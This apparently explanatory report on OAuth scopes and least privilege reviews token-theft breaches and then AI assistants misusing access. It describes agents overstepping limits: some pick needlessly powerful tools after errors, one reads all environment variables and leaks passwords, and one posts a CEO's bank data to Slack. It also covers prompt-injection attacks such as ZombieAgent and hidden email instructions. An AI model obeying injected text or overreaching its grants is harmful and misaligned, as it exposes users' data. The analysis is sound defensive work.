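Niantic, the game's developer, said it had requested full access by mistake and had used only each player's user ID and email address. It said Google had confirmed this. Outside engineers disagreed about whether the permission would have let the game read mail. Google reduced the permission, and Niantic released a corrected version within days.

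This is the clearest case for a narrower scope, since the game needed only a basic profile and Google already offered a scope for that. Nobody reported any harm, but with full access to millions of accounts, Niantic would have been an attractive target for anyone who wanted to steal tokens. The narrower scope would have removed that risk.

### People reading Gmail

In July 2018, Douglas MacMillan reported in the Wall Street Journal that employees of some developers of shopping and mail apps had read users' Gmail messages. Many users who connected such apps probably assumed that only software would read their mail. At Return Path, which analyses marketing email, two analysts had read about 8,000 messages to train the company's software. Employees of Edison Software, which makes a mail app, had read the mail of hundreds of users while building a feature that suggests replies. Both companies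 said their user agreements covered the practice, and MacMillan found no sign that they had otherwise misused the data.

Return Path's analysts were reading mail because its software had mistaken many personal messages for commercial ones. A scope limited to commercial mail would have kept most personal messages from the company, but Google would have needed software to sort the mail, and that software would also have made mistakes. A narrower scope would have changed little for Edison, because a mail app has to handle all of a user's mail, so a rule about who may read the messages fits that case better.

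Google introduced such rules in October 2018 after Project Strobe, an internal review of outside developers' access to its users' data. Only apps that directly improve email, such as mail programs, backup services and productivity tools, could access Gmail data. Developers could no longer use the data to target advertising, and their employees could read messages only in a few situations, such as when the user consented for specific messages. Google also required a security assessment, which it expected to cost between $15,000 and $75,000 or more.

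Google's restricted tier began with these rules. They changed who could hold a broad Gmail scope and what those apps could do with the data, but they did not narrow the scope itself. Project Strobe also promised a separate consent dialog for each permission, but Google did not give users of Workspace add-ons a choice over each permission until 2025.

### Drift

Companies put Drift, a chat tool with an AI agent, on their websites to talk to visitors. Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that connected the tool to customers' accounts at Salesforce and elsewhere.

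Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Between March and June 2025, attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services cloud environment and took customers' tokens.

In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered the GitHub account or how they got from there into the cloud environment. Mandiant's closing summary adds that they used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets and copied some from Drift's settings, but it does not explain how they got the tokens.

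From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the stolen OAuth tokens to export data from one company's Salesforce account after another. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the exported records for passwords and cloud service keys. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI* (2025).

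The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the attackers could reach only the accounts in an organisation that had been connected to Drift. An app with access to every mailbox in the organisation would have exposed far more mail.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published the most detailed account by a customer. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it. On 12 August, an attacker signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the Drift integration's credential and listed every type of record there. Over the next few days, the attacker studied how the company handled support requests and checked how many queries Salesforce would allow. On 17 August, the attacker spent just over three minutes exporting data, including the text of Cloudflare's support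 cases, where customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys. Cloudflare searched the same text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, three days after the export, and Cloudflare heard about the attack on 23 August.

A website chatbot may need to add a contact or open a support case, but it has no obvious need to read the text of old cases. If Cloudflare's integration could have worked without that access, a narrower grant would have kept the attacker from getting any support cases or any of the 104 tokens. Cloudflare doesn't list the integration's permissions or say which ones it needed, so this is an inference from the product's purpose. The company advises others to give integrations the least access they need and never to connect a vendor through an administrator's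 account.

That last piece of advice matters because Salesforce's general `api` scope lets an app access whatever the connected user can access. To keep an integration from accessing support cases, a company has to restrict the user account behind it. The consent screen would show the same scope whether or not the account was restricted.

**Why the tokens failed at Okta.** Okta also used Drift, and the attackers tried its tokens too. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says the attempts failed because of Okta's access controls, which include accepting a vendor's requests only from network addresses the vendor has declared. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that the company had seen a short burst of attempts from other addresses. Many companies don't set such limits because they have to configure them by hand with information from every vendor.

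Okta also recommends binding each token to the app that received it, so that a thief can't use the token from another machine. Okta's escape from the breach is good evidence that the address limit works. Neither measure narrows what the real app can do, and both would be weaker against an attacker who sends requests through the vendor's servers.

### Gainsight

Gainsight makes software that helps companies keep their existing customers. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce told the company that someone was using its tokens from unfamiliar addresses. The next day, people claiming to be the attackers emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens. Okta says more than 200 organisations were involved.

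Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* says the 285 tokens dated from between October 2017 and August 2023. The attackers tested about 250 of them on 22 October 2025 to find out which still worked, then used those between 16 and 19 November. Salesforce revoked all of the integration's active tokens in response.

Mandiant and CrowdStrike, another security company, never found out where the tokens came from. Gainsight's logs went back only one year and contained no sign of the theft. The full set of stolen tokens matched what Gainsight had stored around August 2023, so they may have leaked from its systems at about that time. They may also have come from computers outside its control. Gainsight decided to assume that they had leaked from its own systems.

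By late November 2025, only about 65 of the 285 tokens (23%) were still in Gainsight's systems. Customers had replaced the others over the years. Gainsight does not say how many of the 285 tokens Salesforce still accepted or how much data the attackers took.

Gainsight names long-lived tokens as the root of the problem, and its own dates support this. If the tokens had expired after a year, the whole file would have been useless by the autumn of 2025. Gainsight now renews its tokens every few hours and lets each refresh token work only once, so an old copy should stop working soon after the real app next renews its access. It also limits which addresses can use the tokens. It added a check on the exchange of authorization codes, which protects new approvals but would not have stopped anyone from using tokens already stolen.

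A narrower scope would have reduced what each working token exposed, but the size of the reduction is unknown because Gainsight doesn't list the permissions. Software for managing customer relationships has good reason to read a lot of customer data. The *Cybersecurity Alert* on the incident from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, advised firms to apply least privilege when they reinstalled the app.

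A token from 2017 may still be in regular use. Some of these customers had probably used Gainsight every week for eight years, and a search for dormant grants like those in Material Security's sample would have missed their tokens.

### Klue

Klue collects information about a company's competitors and turns it into "battlecards", short notes for sales staff. Its customers could connect it to Salesforce, Google Drive, SharePoint, Slack and other services.

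Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes an attack that took about a day. On 11 June 2026, an attacker used a stolen GitHub access token to add code to the service that ran Klue's integrations. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. Salesforce warned Klue on 12 June, and Klue shut down the affected systems that morning and replaced its OAuth credentials. According to Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026), Klue did not revoke the credentials for all customers until 13 June.

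Accounts differ on how the attacker got in. Huntress, a security company that lost data, said the attacker used a long-dormant credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype (Help Net Security, *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*, 2026). In its first statement, Klue mentioned a "legacy credential" (CRN, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). In a later summary, Klue named the GitHub token and said CrowdStrike could not tell how the attacker had obtained it. All three accounts may refer to the same credential, but the summary does not mention the prototype. If Huntress is right, the forgotten access belonged to Klue, and its customers could not have found it by reviewing their own grants.

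FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) lists more than a dozen organisations that confirmed they were affected, many of them security companies. LastPass, which makes a password manager, had contact details, sales data and support-case data stolen from Salesforce. It had also connected Klue to Gong, a sales-call analysis tool, but found no evidence that the attacker took anything from it. Kinsella's *The impact of the Klue breach on Tines and our customers* (2026) reports that the attacker reached only Salesforce at Tines, an automation company. Tines has since reviewed the permissions of its other integrations and its procedure for disconnecting vendors.

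Shorter token lifetimes would have helped little, because the attacker collected fresh tokens inside Klue's own service and used them at once. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) says that data thefts of this kind did not set off the usual warnings about suspicious sign-ins. In both the Klue and Gainsight cases, the vendor first learned of the misuse from Salesforce, which could see that the requests were coming from the wrong place.

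Narrower permissions limited the damage in some Klue customers' accounts. Datadog found that the attacker requested as much data as possible from many kinds of record, including sales opportunities, contracts and support cases. Some requests failed because the integration's account wasn't allowed to read that kind of record. A tool that gives sales staff notes on competitors may well need sales opportunities, but support cases seem harder to justify. If Klue had not had access to support cases, LastPass would probably have lost only its contact and sales data.

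### Context.ai and Vercel

Context.ai released an AI Office Suite in June 2025. Its AI agents could build documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and another feature let them act in a user's other applications through an outside service. Vercel, a web hosting company, was not a customer, but Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says at least one Vercel employee apparently signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

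In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired CrowdStrike, notified one customer it believed was affected, and shut down the environment and the product. It did not learn until April, through information from Vercel and its own further investigation, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens.

Closing a product does not revoke its Google tokens. Context.ai says the theft happened before it shut down the environment, but does not say when the intruder used the Vercel employee's token or whether anyone had revoked the tokens in March.

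Vercel (2026) reported in its first bulletin, on 19 April, that the attacker used access gained through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there got into the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into one of Vercel's internal environments and read some customers' environment variables, which are settings their software needs when it runs.

Vercel customers can mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back later. The attacker read variables without this mark. Vercel calls them "non-sensitive" because of this setting, but they can still contain secrets. It told customers to treat any passwords, signing keys or database credentials among them as exposed.

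Vercel first found a limited group of affected customers and later a small number of additional accounts. It also found a few compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to this attack. With help from GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that the attacker had not tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes. It closed the incident on 16 October.

Neither company has published the scopes the employee granted. "Allow All" is not the name of a Google scope, and Context.ai does not say whether the words come from Google's consent screen or from its own product. The grant may have included mail, files, both or something else.

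Neither Context.ai nor Vercel explains how a token led to the takeover of an account. A stolen OAuth token does not normally reveal the password or let the thief sign in as the user. Context.ai says only that the attacker used a token to "access" Vercel's Google Workspace, while Vercel says the attacker took over the employee's account. The two companies may be describing the same access in different words, or the attacker may have taken a further step that neither has made public.

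Other reports are not a reliable way to fill these gaps. The security company Trend Micro (2026) says the intrusion began in about February 2026. An earlier version of its analysis put the start at about June 2024 and marked that date as confirmed, although Context.ai did not release the office suite until a year later.

Without knowing the scopes and the missing step, nobody outside the two companies can say whether a narrower grant would have stopped the attack. A grant limited to chosen files would probably have prevented it if the attacker got into the Vercel account with something found in the employee's mail, but would have made no difference if the attacker found a password in a document that the employee had chosen to share with the AI tool.

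Vercel could also have prevented the grant. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed an employee to approve broad access to a company account. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but Vercel doesn't dispute this in its bulletin. Google lets organisations block outside apps, and a block would have worked whatever scopes the app requested. Vercel recommends that other administrators check for Context.ai's app, which had hundreds of users across many organisations.

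### Four faults compared

The cases differ in what went wrong, and narrower scopes address only one of the four faults in this table.

| Case | Scope too broad | Tokens too long-lived | Grant forgotten | Vendor held many customers' tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Yes, it covered friends | Not a factor | Not a factor | Not a factor; the developer passed on the data |
| Pokémon Go | Yes, by mistake | Not a factor | Not a factor | Yes, but no reported theft |
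| Gmail developers | For Return Path, yes; for Edison, probably not | Not a factor | Possibly, for some users | Yes, but no reported theft |
| Drift | Probably, at Cloudflare | Unknown | No evidence | Yes |
| Gainsight | Unknown | Yes, up to eight years old | Possibly, for some customers | Probably, but the source of the leak is unknown |
| Klue | Probably, where it covered support cases | Not a factor | Klue's own credential, by Huntress's account | Yes |
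| Context.ai and Vercel | Apparently, but the scopes are unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

The three older cases are mainly about how much a developer could see. In the thefts since 2025, the main problem is that one vendor's tokens opened many companies' accounts. A customer that had given Drift very little access would have lost less, but the attackers would still have had hundreds of other customers' tokens.

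An app can avoid this problem by not storing tokens. Many of the apps that Li and colleagues studied need access only while the user is present, so their developers could probably do without refresh tokens. That would be harder for the apps in these thefts, because a website chatbot has to work when nobody at the company is online. Limiting where their tokens work is more practical, and Okta's experience with Drift suggests that this can be effective.

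The mail task's ban on sending would not prevent a similar theft. The Drift, Gainsight and Klue attackers came to copy data, and a thief who stole the token from the assistant's maker could copy the whole mailbox without permission to send anything.

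## How AI assistants use the access they hold

The attackers in the Drift and Klue cases had to break into a vendor to reach its customers' data, but someone who wants to misuse an AI assistant's access may only need to email its user. An ordinary add-on fetches a message when its code directs it to, while an assistant's language model chooses each action based on the text it reads, including the user's request and any emails, files and web pages it opens along the way. Gmail checks each request's token and scope, but both can be valid even if text written by a stranger prompted the request.

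Assistants can also misuse their access when nobody is attacking them. An assistant may pick a more powerful tool than the job needs, or make a mistake such as sending a report to the wrong place. Narrower grants help much more with some of these failures than with others.

### Instructions from strangers

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) applies this old computer security idea to AI agents. For example, a support agent that can issue refunds also reads tickets that anyone can write. Someone could write a ticket that tricks the agent into sending a refund to the wrong account, without stealing its credentials or exceeding its permissions.

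The usual way to mislead an assistant is prompt injection, which means putting instructions in something the assistant reads, such as an email, so that it follows them. This works because the model receives both the user's request and the email as text, and doesn't reliably distinguish instructions from information. The email's sender doesn't need an account in the user's organisation or anyone's approval on a consent screen.

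The assistant can't avoid this risk in the mail task, because it has to read what the client wrote. A scope limited to one client's messages would exclude mail from every other sender, but it wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over the client's account.

Even an assistant that can only read can do harm. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes phishing emails, studied by the security company Barracuda, with hidden text written for AI assistants. One contained an instruction for a summarising assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's bank details. The assistant would only have to read mail and write a summary, and the user would then make the payment. Heaton advises checking the original message before acting on anything an assistant suggests about payments.

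In other cases, the damage depends on how much the assistant can reach. Parkinson and colleagues, who propose adjustable agent permissions, describe an attack on a coding agent connected to GitHub. Someone reportedly planted an instruction in a public repository that led the agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. With one type of GitHub token, an agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have stopped the attack, although the user's next job might need more access.

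Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which injected text presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action 19% of the time on average, compared with 60% for 12 cheaper models that companies might use for large volumes of work. Individual models ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never attempted it, to GPT-4o mini, which always did. The wording also made a large difference. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials when the injected text asked for it crudely, and in all of them when the text made it look like part of the task.

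These figures count attempts, which the test environment blocked. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents on Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 84.8% for injection attacks on agents with real tools. Results vary so much between models and wordings that an average is not a good guide to the risk in a particular product.

### ZombieAgent and ChatGPT's connectors

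*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, demonstrates prompt injection through ChatGPT's connectors. Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account that was connected to ChatGPT. The attack started when the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, such as summarise the inbox. ChatGPT read the email along with the others, followed the instructions and sent private data to an outside server. The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

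Radware says the same techniques could work through Outlook, Google Drive, Slack, Teams and other connected services. Each service can contain both data to steal and an attacker's instructions. If someone connects both Gmail and Drive, instructions in an email could therefore get the assistant to access their Drive files, which neither grant would allow by itself.

In another version, the user shared a file with ChatGPT once, and the file planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT followed them in later chats too. OpenAI had tried to keep memory and connectors apart, but Radware found a gap. Disconnecting Gmail would protect the mailbox from then on, but would presumably leave the planted memory in place.

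A third version of ZombieAgent collected addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same email to those people. The fake Google Docs app spread in a similar way in 2017, but each new victim had to approve it. ZombieAgent would not need new approval from anyone who had already connected a mailbox to ChatGPT.

The theft would have worked even if the assistant could read mail but not send it, because the data left through ChatGPT's ability to open web pages, which Gmail's scopes don't cover. Okta's defence against the stolen Drift tokens wouldn't have stopped it either, because the requests to Gmail came from the real app. Radware (2026) adds that the theft happened entirely in OpenAI's cloud, so a company's own devices and network would have recorded nothing.

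Radware reported the problem to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* gives the same months. Radware doesn't say what OpenAI changed.

The fix closed one attack route, but there had been others. Eight days before reporting ZombieAgent, Radware (2025) had announced ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. In response to earlier attacks, OpenAI had also tightened its rules on opening links, but ZombieAgent got around them.

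All of this was a demonstration by Radware, which sells security products. Its announcement says attackers are already exploiting the "blind spot" that such agents create, but names no victim.

### Software that checks the tool but not the call

Many developers build agents with a framework, ready-made software that passes the model's choices to its tools. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three frameworks: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. By default, all three limit which tools a model can use. None checks whether the details of a call, such as its amount or recipient, are allowed before running it.

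In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a simulated shop and a scripted model response containing an instruction to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change because the tool existed and the account number was in the right format.

OAuth doesn't fill this gap, because a token doesn't record what the user wanted. If an assistant's developer relies on a framework's defaults and a broad grant, there may be no check on who receives a message.

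Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call these defaults vulnerabilities, since developers can add their own checks and Stripe's servers may apply others. Mellafe Zuvic also built a tool that checks each call, and so had a reason to stress the gap. But the claim is narrow, and anyone can check it against the public code.

### Choosing more power than the job needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose needlessly powerful tools when nobody is trying to mislead them. For instance, an agent asked about a meeting might have one tool that reads only the calendar and another that can also reach mail and files. Either would answer the question, but the second exposes much more if something goes wrong.

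The ToolPrivBench benchmark has 544 simulated tasks. Each offers six tools that could do the whole job, three with limited privileges and three with more than the job needs. In one task, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, which skips the usual checks and notifications.

The limited tools returned a temporary error at first, such as a notice that the system was down for maintenance. The agent had five turns in which to retry, try another tool or stop. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the limited ones.

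Six of the eleven models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of tasks. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors made these choices more likely. GPT-5.2 made 53 of them: 5 before any limited tool had failed, 13 after trying one limited tool, and 35 after trying two.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. One small model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A second model's rate fell slightly. This isn't very surprising, because a request to update a personnel record is harmless, so there is nothing to refuse. Training on tool choice worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities.

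Something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer instead and leaked live passwords.

### Telling agents what their tools can do

An agent may choose a powerful tool because it doesn't know how powerful the tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in October by running eight models on all 544 tasks. They labelled each tool's description with its type of privilege (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In some runs, they also told the model to use the least privilege it could and to retry at the same privilege level after an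 error.

Labels describing a tool's privileges reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave only a tool's response time didn't reduce them on any model, so the reduction came from the information about privilege.

Most of the improvement was a delay, however. ToolPrivBench doesn't count a powerful tool that an agent uses after each limited tool has failed once, even though every limited tool would have worked on a second try. With labels, several models worked through all the limited tools and then used a powerful one anyway. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model on which labels helped most:

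| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

ToolPrivBench's main measure can make a model look more careful than it is. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in only 18.0% of tasks, but used one at some point in 87.3%. Some of this use is understandable, since an agent that has seen three tools fail can't be sure that a retry will work.

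Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious model, and it finished only 19.9% of tasks when it received nothing extra. It usually tried each limited tool once, reported the errors and stopped. For saving draft replies, most people would probably prefer that to an assistant that looks for another way to get access.

The rates are rough. Parkinson and colleagues reran four of the six models that had exceeded 30% in the original study, and two fell well below 30%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 55.9% to 12.9%, partly because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 31.8% to 18.6%. The two studies differed in details such as the order of the tools. Newer models may also behave differently. Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft the labels but did not test it as an agent.

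### Access left over from earlier steps

An assistant may need a permission for only one step of a job but keep it until the job ends or longer. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this excess by counting the permissions that the agent holds but doesn't need at each step, then adding up the counts.

An agent might need to read a file, change a setting and send a message, with a different permission for each step. If it holds all three permissions throughout, then at each step it has two it doesn't need, which adds up to six across the three steps. If it gets each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total is three. If each permission also expires after its step, the total is zero.

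The researchers applied this to 12 scripted jobs, where the same three approaches gave average totals of 26, 13 and 0. No model was involved, and the numbers follow from how the researchers wrote the jobs. They still show a limit of asking for access gradually, as MCP recommends. Waiting to ask halved the total, but left the agent with as many permissions it had finished using as if it had held everything from the start. Reducing those requires revoking permissions.

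Yu and colleagues also ran a simulated mail job with a real model, the small and fairly old Qwen2 7B, which had to read a message, draft a reply, send it with approval and archive the message. After the approved reply, the researchers injected a request for a second message to an outsider. That message went out in all nine runs where the model still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The model completed the original job in every run.

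This test was very small, and the researchers specified exactly which permission each step needed, which a real system would have to work out. It still illustrates why a one-hour access token is a loose limit for an agent. The agent might finish the approved reply in a few seconds, but the token would still work for the rest of the hour.

### A bank balance in the company Slack

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, wanted a monthly report on his personal bank accounts. Mac set up a "CFO" agent with read-only access to the accounts, according to Heaton, who retells an October 2026 Business Insider report. Mac told the agent to report only to him, in a group chat with his agents called "My Personal Exec Team".

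On its first monthly run, Mac's agent, a Grok Bot made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, posted the report on his finances in his company's "Exec-team" Slack channel. Colleagues could see his balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. The head of product assumed that Mac had meant to post the company's balance. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, quotes Mac as saying that the agent had posted the report "As me". When Mac confronted the agent, it replied that it was to blame and would delete the post.

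There was no attack, and both services seem to have enforced their permissions correctly. The agent only read bank data, which the bank connection allowed, and posted in Slack under Mac's name, which the Slack connection evidently allowed. Mac had told the model to report only to him, but neither his bank nor Slack received that instruction.

The similar names help explain the mistake, but the agent could make it only because it had access to Slack. Heaton says Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and that all of them shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer, which is consistent with Heaton's account. If each agent had had its own connections, the CFO agent could still have confused the two names, but it could not have posted in the company's channel.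 Mac responded by disconnecting everything, including his Google account, calendars and payments.

This is one man's account of one incident, though he published screenshots of his exchange with the agent. Heaton's firm reports that coding agents at more than 300 organisations have also accidentally made over 13,000 internal screenshots public.

### What a narrower grant would have changed

In all these cases, the assistant appears to have stayed within the access it held. None involved a stolen token or a scope that a service failed to enforce, so a provider that checked only tokens and scopes would have found nothing wrong. The cases differ in how much a narrower grant would have helped.

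| Case | Failure | Effect of a narrower grant |
|---|---|---|
| Fake task about a supplier's bank details | Injected instructions | None, if the assistant could still read the email |
| ZombieAgent | Injected instructions | Less data to steal, but the attack would still work |
| Private GitHub repositories | Injected instructions, with more access than the job needed | Would have stopped it |
| ToolPrivBench | Needless privilege | Would remove the choice, if the agent had only the limited tools |
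| Leaked passwords | Needless privilege and a mistake | Would have stopped it, if the assistant could not read the variables |
| Bank report in Slack | A mistake, with access the agent didn't need | Would have stopped it, if the agent had no access to Slack |

Needless privilege is the easiest of these failures to prevent with scopes, because an agent can't choose a tool that its grant doesn't support. But someone has to know in advance which tools the job needs. In ToolPrivBench, the limited tools were enough by design, whereas an assistant that handles many kinds of request will sometimes need the powerful ones.

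A narrower grant can also prevent a mistake or block an injected instruction, but only if the harmful action needs a permission that the job doesn't. Without `Mail.Send` on Microsoft 365, for example, the assistant can't send a reply through Graph, whether by mistake or because of an instruction in an email. A mistake or an injected instruction could still lead it to delete the client's messages or put a false claim in the weekly summary.

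## What a scope can and cannot say

The damage an assistant can do within Gmail or Microsoft 365 depends on how much its grant allows beyond what the task needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) provides a notation for comparing what a grant allows with what a task needs.

Let M(s) be the set of operations that a scope s allows. A grant F is a set of scopes, and its footprint A(F) is the union of what they allow:

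A(F) = ⋃ M(s), taken over every scope s in F

A task T is also a set of operations. The grant is sufficient if A(F) contains all of T. The excess, A(F) − T, is everything the grant allows that the task doesn't need.

Xu defines an operation as an API method, such as "get a message", regardless of which message the app gets. Google and Microsoft publish tables of methods and the scopes each one accepts, so this definition makes footprints easy to compute. But it hides most of the excess in the mail task, because reading 12 messages and reading the whole mailbox use the same method. In the count below, each message is a separate operation.

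Suppose the mailbox holds 40,000 messages, including 12 the client sent this week, and the user has 500 contacts. To keep the numbers finite, the count ignores the contents of drafts and messages, addresses outside the contact list, and minor powers such as changing old drafts.

| Operation | Task needs | Gmail grant allows | Microsoft grant allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a particular message | 12 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
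| Save a draft to a particular contact | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Send mail to a particular contact | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Delete a particular received message | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Total | 13 | 41,000 | 80,500 |

On both services, the assistant can read 40,000 messages but the task needs only 12, so 99.97% of the messages it can read are excess. The Microsoft grant has about twice the total excess because it allows deletion. Many users would still prefer it, since they can often restore a deleted message but can't take back a sent one. Looking at what the excess contains is therefore more useful than looking at its size.

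### Operators and operands

Sharma and colleagues trace this excess to how scopes divide permissions. They split an operation into an operator (the kind of action) and its operands (the particulars). In "transfer $100 to Bob", the operator is the transfer, and the operands are the amount and the recipient. With an ordinary scope, the bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers. The user must either allow transfers of any amount to anyone or give up on the task.

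The obvious remedy is a narrower scope, such as one for transfers of up to $500. Sharma and colleagues argue that no amount of refinement would be enough, for three reasons:

- **Operands combine.** A bank that offered a scope for each of 500 payees at each of 20 spending limits would need 10,000 scopes, and adding a choice of currencies would multiply that number again.
- **Quantities vary continuously.** A catalogue has to divide amounts into steps, so a user who wants to pay $100 may find that the nearest scope allows $500.
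- **Some values don't exist yet.** If the user says "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", the amount depends on what Citi reports during the task.

The first two reasons apply to a fixed catalogue of names. OAuth doesn't require one, because it lets each provider decide what its scope strings mean. A bank could accept a string that contains a payee and an amount, without having to list every combination.

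The third reason is more serious because it applies to any value the user must approve in advance, however the app writes the request. If the user approved a ceiling, the agent could pay any amount up to it. The user could instead approve the rule "a quarter of the balance" and leave the bank to check the result. PAuth, the system Sharma and colleagues propose, takes roughly this approach.

The mail task has the same problem in a milder form. When the user approves the grant, nobody has searched for the 12 messages yet, so the request can't list them, though it could still describe them by sender and date.

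### Scopes that restrict objects

Some existing scopes limit operands. A file's identifier is an operand of the call that fetches the file, and Google's per-file scope, `drive.file`, restricts which identifiers will work. In a Google developer forum post, *How to download file from google drive with drive.file scope?*, Yan_Zexuan describes getting a "not found" error with this scope, although the same code could fetch the file with `drive.readonly`.

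Microsoft's resource-specific consent and `Selected` permissions also limit which objects an app can access. The `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected` permission, for example, can cover a single file or a folder. Access to a folder includes every file in it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026). The name of the similar permission for list items doesn't mention files, but Microsoft says an app with this permission can work with them too, because SharePoint treats every file as a list item.

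A permission can limit both what an app can access and for how long. Merill's *Files.ReadWrite.Selected* lists a preview permission that lets an app read and write files for several hours after a user selects them. It works only for Office 365 file handlers, which are apps that open particular file types.

These permissions don't require a separate scope name for each file. Every app that requests `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected` uses the same string, and SharePoint keeps a separate record of which files each app may use, so one scope can work for millions of files. But an administrator has to look up that record to find out what an app can reach.

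SharePoint was well suited to `Selected` permissions because it already kept detailed permissions. HandsOnTek's *Microsoft SharePoint* (2023) reproduces a Microsoft plan to offer them at every level where an item could already have different permissions from its containing folder or site. A service without such detailed permissions would have to create them first.

The user can select only objects that already exist, so they can't choose in advance an email that the client will send tomorrow. A permission for one mail folder would solve this if a filter moved the client's messages there, but neither provider offers a mail scope limited to a single folder.

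Restricting which object an app can act on still doesn't restrict the other operands. For example, an app that may edit only one chosen spreadsheet can put any number in any cell. Sharma and colleagues are therefore right about amounts and text, but their claim is too broad when applied to objects.

### Structured requests

In May 2023, the IETF published a more general way to request particular operations, called Rich Authorization Requests. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines a parameter called `authorization_details`, which an app can use instead of scopes or alongside them. The parameter contains a list of objects written in JSON, a common text format for data. In the main example, an app requests permission to pay €123.50 to "Merchant A".

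A request for the mail task might look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "mail_messages",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "sender": "client@example.com",
    "received_since": "2026-11-30"
  },
  {
    "type": "mail_drafts",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "recipient": "client@example.com"
  }
]
```

Each object must have a type, which determines what other fields it may contain. The standard suggests a few common fields, such as `actions` for the operations the app requests and `identifier` for a specific resource, but each API defines its own types. The two types here, and the fields for sender, date and recipient, are made up for this example.

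The request has two objects because each object covers every combination of the actions and data types it lists. If an app uses one object to ask to read and write contacts and photos, it gets all four combinations. If it asks to read contacts in one object and to write photos in another, it gets only those two permissions.

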